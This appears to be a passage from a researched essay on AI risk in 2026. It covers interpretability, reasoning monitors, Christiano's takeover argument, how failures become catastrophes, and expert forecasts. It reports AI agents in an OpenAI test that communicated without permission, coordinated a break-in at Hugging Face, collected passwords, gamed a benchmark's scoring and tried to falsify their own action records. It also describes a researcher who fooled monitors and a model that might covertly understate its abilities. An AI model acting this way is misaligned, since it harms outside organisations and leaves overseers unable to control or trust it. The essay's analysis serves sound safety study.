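These problems would matter less if developers could inspect a model's internals to check its goals. Interpretability research aims to make this possible by explaining a model's internal activity in terms people can understand.

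Wang and colleagues provide one of the better demonstrations, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate components, many with a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million components, they picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful fine-tuning, then narrowed these to the ten that most influenced misaligned behaviour. The most important seemed to represent a "toxic persona". When the researchers strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned versions, the misalignment subsided. In some cases, they could use this component to detect misalignment before their ordinary tests did.

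This is a real achievement, but the researchers knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, could provoke it at will, and could compare the same model before and after. A developer worried about an unknown aim in a new model has none of these advantages. The component also indicates only that the model is acting like a certain kind of character, not what it would do if someone gave it a company's payroll to run. And if misalignment appears only in response to a particular cue, a reading taken without that cue may look normal.

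Companies therefore rely heavily on the simpler method of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled a company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are the equivalent of a model's written reasoning.

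A model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring only while it reflects what the model is doing. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also wrote that if Astra tried to covertly understate its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as the AI policy newsletter Transformer noted. Marcus Williams, a monitoring researcher at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety work.

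Checking the work of AI systems has been effective so far, much as it is for most employers, who cannot read their employees' minds either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved some deception. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. However, METR relied mostly on public reports and cannot rule out worse cases that companies kept quiet about or never noticed.

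### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. This is the most closely studied case of AI agents acting outside their instructions.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents working on those tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them left a message where others could find it.

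*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. According to OpenAI, they obtained limited private data and passwords for the company's internal systems.

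METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct codes without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes, without attacking Hugging Face.

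Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined in anyway. One held back for lack of authorisation until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They did look for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, with the scoring program as their target, and succeeded in small trials in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.

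OpenAI identified several causes. The agents cheated, almost never gave up on impossible tasks, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. The company believes the unauthorised communication began when training to work in teams carried over in an unintended way. A training run that contributed to the main model involved had also reinforced this more elaborate kind of cheating, which became more common during the run.

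People also made mistakes. OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for its customers' models, and its monitoring of written reasoning did not cover these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not know how significant this was.

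The outside investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they examined and could remove confidential material. They had so many transcripts that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not test the main model themselves, and they did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

The episode gives some support to both sides of the dispute over instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the group, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. But the episode fits LeCun's view better on self-preservation, because agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, and some ended their own runs to give the others information.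 A defender of instrumental convergence could answer that an agent will sacrifice itself if its goal is the group's success. That may be right, but an argument consistent with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice doesn't help much in predicting what a particular agent will do.

### Other incidents in 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The Anadolu Agency's report on the disclosure said that the tests had been wrongly configured, which makes the breaches harder to interpret. If testers tell a model to attack a target and mistakenly put a real company within its reach, the model may have done what they asked.

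The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. All 19 came from 10 runs, or about 8% of the total. With so few runs, the true rate of such runs could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. An agent that took one unsanctioned action was quite likely to take another, so the average of one action every six or seven runs would overstate how many runs were affected.

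### Two readings of the incidents

Some people see these events as early signs of loss of control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot". OpenAI used the same phrase, and paused some of its training afterwards. Others see badly configured tests, behaviour that the testers provoked, and ordinary security failures. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he described it as somewhat cautious.

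The readings lead to different predictions:

| Situation | If these are early signs of loss of control | If these are faulty tests and security failures |
|---|---|---|
| Developers apply their normal safeguards to tests | Incidents become rarer, but some continue and are harder to spot | Incidents almost stop |
| Agents can solve their tasks or safely give up | Some agents still exceed their instructions | Nearly all agents stay within them |
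| Models become more capable | Incidents get worse under the same safeguards | Incidents get no worse once developers fix the known flaws |
| People use agents for ordinary work | Similar behaviour appears | The behaviour stays largely confined to tests |

OpenAI's follow-up experiments support the milder reading. OpenAI repeated the test and found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack computer systems more than 100-fold. It also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The role of impossible tasks also supports this reading, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

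But a 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs so many agents. If safeguards cut the share of agents that would start an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, there is still a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would start it. In July, a single agent found the first working passwords and later the first way in. Of the 533 agents that had spent some hours on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Better safeguards would presumably also make agents less willing to join an attack that another agent started, but testing agents one at a time wouldn't show whether they had.

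Misconfiguration also can't explain everything. Agents had started leaving messages for one another during training in May, well before the test that led to the break-in. METR believes that most of the publicly sourced incidents in its catalogue happened during real use. A weak barrier explains how the agents got out, but not why so many carried on after writing that they shouldn't.

The evidence does not fully support the more alarming reading either. The agents were trying to get a high test score, and nothing in METR's findings suggests a lasting plan against people. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but even he says that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged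 that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small operation without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

For now, the most reasonable view is that ordinary security failures let the agents out and misalignment led them to use the opportunity. Fixing the security failures reduces the damage from misalignment but doesn't eliminate it.

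Test results from later models will be hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The new training may have worked, or the model may have become better at recognising tests or hiding what it was doing. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its results can show. METR had raised this problem in June, when it called Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, and that no outside tester could resolve the question before release without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

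## How a failure could become a catastrophe

The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained some private data and passwords, which was serious for the company but hardly noticeable to most other people. For an unexpected act by an AI system to harm a whole society, it would have to spread, happen too fast for people to stop, or destroy something irreplaceable. Most of the conditions that allow this are familiar from aviation, finance and nuclear power, where engineers have already found ways to counter them.

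### One flaw in many copies

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. By Microsoft's estimate, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries lost their systems on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. The computers failed together because they ran the same software; their owners would never all have made the same mistake on the same morning.

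A popular AI model creates the same exposure. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI agents to pay their suppliers, and each agent has a 1% chance of a serious error on any given day. If the errors are independent, about ten firms have one each day. If all the firms use one model and the same kind of invoice triggers the error, no firm has one on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 have one on the other day. The average is ten errors a day in both cases, so a firm that checks only its own error rate can't tell which situation it is in.

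CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, and an AI developer can do the same by giving a new model to a small group of customers first. Customers can keep an older model ready or use a second supplier. Staged release is less useful against a flaw that appears only after a rare cue, as in the models described earlier that misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fishing.

### Action faster than people can respond

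The American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its staff had left old code on one of eight servers, and the system made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent employees 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody acted on them.

Automatic safeguards can act quickly enough to interrupt a fast-moving failure. During the "flash crash" of May 2010, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and the contract's price then began to recover.

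AI developers need similar brakes because they run more agents than people can watch. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* An automatic monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower monitor flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Such monitoring can stop an agent within seconds, but only if it identifies the action as harmful.

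### Tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have many parts that interact in ways operators can't foresee. They are also tightly coupled, which means that each step follows the last too quickly or rigidly to leave room for fixing a mistake.

His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators reasonably concluded from the misleading panel that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

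Agents can tighten the coupling in an ordinary office. A clerk who moves figures from the purchasing system to the payroll system may notice an absurd figure, whereas an agent may pass it straight to another agent. Firms can restore some slack by delaying large payments, holding spare stock and keeping staff who can do the work by hand. These measures cost money that firms may have adopted AI to save. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices can add to the complexity that causes accidents.

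Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have Perrow's two features and still run for years with very few accidents, because staff train constantly and routinely report small errors. So "inevitable" was probably too strong, but those organisations had decades of practice with equipment that changed slowly.

### Misuse by people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The attackers had posed as employees of a security firm and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless. Claude also slowed them down by reporting passwords that did not work.

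AI makes misuse more dangerous partly because it replaces accomplices. A large crime used to require many skilled people, any of whom might refuse, boast or go to the police. Developers can train models to refuse and close suspicious accounts, as Anthropic did. Targets can also fix known flaws and limit what one stolen password gives access to, which helps against human attackers as well.

### Competition that shortens testing

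A company that delays a product for three months of extra testing bears most of the cost, while much of the benefit goes to other people. When Airbus offered airlines a more efficient version of its A320 jet, Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, which it sold partly on the promise that existing 737 pilots would need no simulator training. The plane's new flight-control software could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people.

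Competition can also punish carelessness. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024, after one of them had dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. But this happens only after an accident that everyone can see and attribute to one firm, which is too late if the first accident is a catastrophe. A testing rule that binds every competitor removes much of the pressure to cut testing short, since none of them falls behind the others by obeying it.

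### Damage that nobody can undo

Some failures do damage that can't be undone. Technicians repaired the computers that CrowdStrike crashed, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Similarly, a hospital can't make stolen patient records secret again, though it can restore a deleted file from a backup.

Actions that are hard to reverse therefore warrant the strictest checks, even if they look routine. An agent might be free to reorganise a database but need a person's approval to erase it. Reliance on AI can also become hard to reverse gradually. If an organisation dismisses everyone who can do a job without AI, it may no longer be able to switch the system off, however badly the system performs.

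### AI that speeds up AI research

AI that accelerates AI research would make progress harder to forecast, because it would change how fast AI systems improve. Safety tests would go out of date sooner, and regulators might have one year to prepare for progress they had expected to take three.

AI can speed up research without making progress accelerate. Suppose each doubling of a model's ability takes twice as much research as the one before. If a doubling makes researchers 1.5 times as productive, the next one takes a third longer, so progress slows. If it makes them 2.5 times as productive, the next one takes 20% less time. In that case, if the first doubling took ten months, the second would take eight and the third 6.4, and any number of doublings would fit within 50 months. In practice, something such as computing power would run short first.

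In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues concluded that this feedback was not yet self-sustaining. Evidence that AI helps researchers a great deal has become much stronger since then, but it does not settle whether the feedback is self-sustaining.

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that people were still involved in every area measured. The index doesn't measure how fast the work advances, and Anthropic found in September that its pace of progress had not doubled in any sustained way.

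METR soon reached a less cautious estimate after its staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a figure of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup.

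METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that is right, Anthropic's pace without AI would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. METR said its figure might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

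Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify, but said that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis within weeks. His reason may be good, but it also shows how competition can keep safety evidence from the public.

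Anthropic employees gave a far higher estimate of the benefit. They thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence because they had answered casually in informal polls. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey when reviewing an earlier company risk report, citing the small sample and how the questions were framed. Even a sincere estimate of 12 could be consistent with METR's. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

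The slower half of the work would then limit how fast research progressed. In September OpenAI acknowledged that progress could be held back by limited computing power and by hard-to-automate tasks, which would take up more of its researchers' time, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). METR saw no major bottleneck that would slow progress at Anthropic within a year, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

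OpenAI published less dramatic figures in November. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate.

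People still supplied most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights.

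OpenAI's measured rate of progress had also risen only a little. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's best models gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on its internal version of a widely used capability index. The article compares this with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI had estimated for the frontier since late 2024. The increase is about 17%, far less than a doubling, although the two estimates cover different periods and models.

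AI is therefore very likely speeding up research at both companies, by an amount that is hard to measure. Governments that watch only released models may be late to notice the speedup. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its pace had not changed apart from one jump, but that its unreleased models made this view much harder to defend. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

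### Christiano's case for catastrophe

Christiano gave one of the fullest recent arguments that these conditions could combine into a disaster in his Hinton Lectures, delivered in Toronto in November 2026. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the American military. His argument runs roughly as follows:

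1. AI takes over more of the work of AI research, and progress speeds up.
2. Within about four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.
3. People can no longer follow how developers build these systems, so they rely on AI to check AI.
4. Training still produces systems that pursue high scores, and some of them come to treat human control as an obstacle.
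5. Those systems use hacking, political persuasion, robots or new weapons to overpower human institutions.
6. People fail to shut them down, partly because anyone who stops using AI falls behind rivals who continue.

Christiano bases much of his case for a speed-up on AI's progress in mathematics. He believes that AI produced more progress there in October 2026 than mathematicians had made in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his caveat that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. Another difference is that a computer can check a formal proof fairly quickly, while testing an idea for training a better model may take weeks on expensive machines.

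As further evidence of rapid progress, he cites a Center for AI Safety test built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did acceptable work on about 40% of the jobs by November, up from under 2% a year earlier. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano, with low confidence, now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from half two months earlier.

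The claim that systems will turn against human control rests on the evidence about training in the previous section. Christiano adds that penalising a model for cheating sometimes teaches it to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he called the harm from the 2026 incidents "very small-scale", but he thinks that far more capable systems trained on a wider range of tasks could do irreversible damage in the same way.

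The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being malicious or conscious, or on a single brilliant machine. Its weakest step is the inference from AI systems cheating on a test to AI systems making a lasting effort to remove human control. Christiano himself says that the Hugging Face agents lacked that ambition. The claim that later systems will acquire it is therefore a prediction about training, and nobody has tested it at the relevant scale.

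### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed most of society over decades while people remained in charge.

They argue that adoption is slow even when a technology works. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had given each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and retrained the workers. Hospitals and power companies have even more reason to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes can kill people and regulators want evidence.

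Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish ability from power, which they define as the capacity to change one's surroundings. A system that writes an excellent plan for running a port has no power over the port until somebody gives it access to the cranes. People decide how much access to give and can take it back. AI also makes its users more capable, so the relevant comparison is between AI and humans who use AI.

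Their third argument is that much safety work belongs outside the model. A salesman and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email, but an email provider can spot one message going to a million addresses, and a bank can hold a suspicious payment. For accidents, they recommend auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on access. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI in these ways.

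### Where the two accounts part

Neither side trusts a model's training to keep it safe. They disagree first about whether AI must spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor think its power depends largely on the access that hospitals, banks and other institutions choose to give it. Christiano's argument requires rapid adoption only inside AI companies, after which AI could use hacking and persuasion to gain access that nobody had granted. There is good evidence of rapid adoption inside the companies. In May, the average OpenAI researcher's agents did half a working day's worth of work each day, and by October they did 5.7 working days' worth. There is no comparable evidence that AI systems could take control of institutions that had kept them out.

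Experts also disagree about how much of an advantage superhuman intelligence would give. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chance and missing information limit performance at many important tasks, and that people with good tools already come close to those limits. For example, a more intelligent forecaster still couldn't predict next month's weather from measurements that are too coarse. Christiano expects the advantage to be decisive, because AI systems would be fast and extremely numerous as well as clever.

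A third dispute is about outside controls. Narayanan and Kapoor favour them because they don't depend on understanding the model. A bank, for example, can hold a suspicious payment without knowing anything about the model that requested it. Christiano doubts that controls will hold once AI systems look for gaps in them and other AI systems write and inspect them. In OpenAI's experiments after the July break-in, ordinary safeguards greatly reduced the agents' tendency to attack but did not eliminate it, which supports both sides.

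Finally, they differ on whether small failures will give enough warning. If systems fail visibly and improve gradually, people can correct them, as they did with electricity. But if systems learn in training to hide their failures while research accelerates, a year with few visible failures could be a bad sign. In 2026 the known failures were visible in the agents' records, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view for now.

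### What an extinction scenario needs

An argument that AI could cause human extinction has to show more than an argument that people could lose control of it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose lasting influence over their future. They set out the links between a first hazard and any of these outcomes, and insist that evidence for one link is not evidence for the next. The events of 2026 support the early links much better than the later ones.

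| Link in the chain | Evidence by late 2026 | What remains unestablished |
|---|---|---|
| AI creates a hazard | Agents under test broke into outside companies | How often this would happen under normal safeguards |
| The hazard has serious effects | Limited theft of data and passwords | Grave harm from AI acting against its developers' intentions |
| The effects spread widely | One software fault crashed millions of computers; about 700 agents joined one attack | That misbehaving AI could spread far beyond its developer's systems and persist |
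| People fail to intervene | Companies missed some early warnings | That AI could keep determined people from stopping it |
| A civilisation-scale disaster follows | None | The whole step |
| Survival and recovery fail | None | Why people in remote and varied places could neither survive nor rebuild |

Sienicki and Sienicki stress the last link, from disaster to extinction, because people often skip it. Humans live in many climates, and some groups could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so a persuasive account of a financial collapse or a regional war falls far short of explaining how humanity could go extinct.

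Small disagreements about each link lead to large disagreements about the result. Six links with a 90% chance each give a 53% chance of the outcome, while six with a 50% chance each give 1.6%. Each link's chance has to be estimated as if the earlier links had held, which can make later links much more likely than they look in isolation. For example, an AI system able to defeat a government's attempts to stop it might also be able to prevent recovery. Blocking one essential link reduces the danger from that chain, but other routes to the same outcome may not depend on that link.

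Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. The practical danger in accelerated research is that capability grows faster than control, which widens the gap. They warn that there is no agreed scale for measuring capability or control, and that a widening gap need not be unsafe if control started well ahead.

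Permanent disempowerment can happen without any of the disasters in the table if people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose the ability to make those decisions, and then lose any realistic way to take them back. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would give people more time to notice, but each step could still be an ordinary business decision that saved money. The process remains reversible as long as institutions keep people who can do the work and have the authority to take it back.

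## What experts expect, and when

Researchers who survey AI experts mostly ask when AI will match people at most kinds of work and how likely it is to do catastrophic harm. Forecasts for AI that can do anybody's job range from a few years from now to near the end of the century, depending on who is asked and how. Estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from a fraction of 1% to 70%.

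### When AGI might arrive

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses.

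The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys a standing panel, which began with 339 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, plus about 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. It asks them when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, using the institute's demanding definition, rather than asking directly when AGI will exist.

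The online publication Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, gives the results.

Two other forecasts often come up in the debate. One is from Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a date, and 80,000 Hours has reported what Metaculus forecasters thought in December 2024. The other is from Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, a small group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. His figure below comes from TubeGraph, an automatic summary of a podcast, so it may not be exact. Both figures are older than the panel's and may have changed.

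| Respondents | When | How many | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | When does the chance reach 50% that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | 1,580 in the whole survey | When does the chance reach 50% that every occupation can be automated? | 2098 |
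| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 339 when the panel began | Will most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists? If so, when? | 80% chance; median 2050 if it happens |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | About 60 when the panel began | Same | 80% chance; median 2047 if it happens |
| AI researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | 103 | When will AI do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person? | 22% say it already does; 24% say within two years; 19% say in three to five |
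| Metaculus forecasters | December 2024 | Open to anyone | When will the first general AI system, with some skill in robotics, appear? | 25% by 2027; 50% by 2031 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | 2025 | 1 | When will AI be better than the best humans at everything? | Median end of 2028 |

The answers to Cybernews's online poll are hard to reconcile. About 66% of the researchers thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, but 52% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have answered without much thought.

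Some well-known people hold views outside most of this range. Christiano said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. That presupposes enormously capable systems by then. Yann LeCun maintains that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that researchers will first have to invent a different kind of system. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another long-standing sceptic, offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet in 2022 that AGI would not exist by 2029. Marcus proposed five tests, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen, and said he would lose if AI passed three. Musk did not take the bet, but Marcus's prediction is more useful than a general expression of doubt because anyone will be able to check it.

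### Why 2050 is not the panel's median date

It is easy to read the panel's result as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the experts gave 2050 as the median date on the assumption that the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100, and they gave that assumption only an 80% chance. To get the overall chance for any year, one has to multiply the two figures:

| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
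|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. If it rises evenly over those years, that happens around 2057.

Even this estimate is approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are separate medians, and the expert at the median on one question may be far from it on the other. But it is much closer than the headline. A pensions department that treated 2050 as an even bet would be off by about seven years, and one that thought AGI was certain to come eventually would overlook a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

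### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts also asks researchers for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and newspapers quote the answer more than any other figure. In the latest round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The question sets no deadline and includes futures in which people survive without power, so the median is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

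The median has doubled since 2023, when it was 5%, but this overstates how much researchers' fears have grown. The mean was already 16.2% that year, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and has risen by only about two points since. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. If 49% had done so, the median would have been lower, quite possibly 5% again.

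In another question, AI Impacts asks respondents to divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the latter. In 2022 the median for "extremely bad" was 5%. This format makes people weigh the good outcomes alongside the bad ones.

Researchers worry more about other harms. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study it cites, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. These two findings are compatible, because researchers can take a risk seriously without making it their main concern.

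The researchers also disagreed about how fast AI should develop. When AI Impacts asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Far more of them, 72%, wanted safety research expanded.

### Two groups that could not agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of specialists and superforecasters. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 forecasters spent four months making predictions, and the institute rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the tournament's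 figure as "near 3 per cent" and omits the superforecasters' estimate.

These figures predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, but the disagreement led to a more informative experiment. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people from both ends of the range to debate for about two months. Neither side moved much towards the other. By the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

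The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement, such as whether testers would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected one of the best of these questions to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one point. Their long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics put the chance of AI doing severe harm to humanity within a thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed and how well people would adapt in the meantime.

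### The newest estimates of serious harm

In May and June 2026 the institute asked its panel about catastrophes short of extinction, and published the answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. With today's population, that would be over 800 million deaths. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

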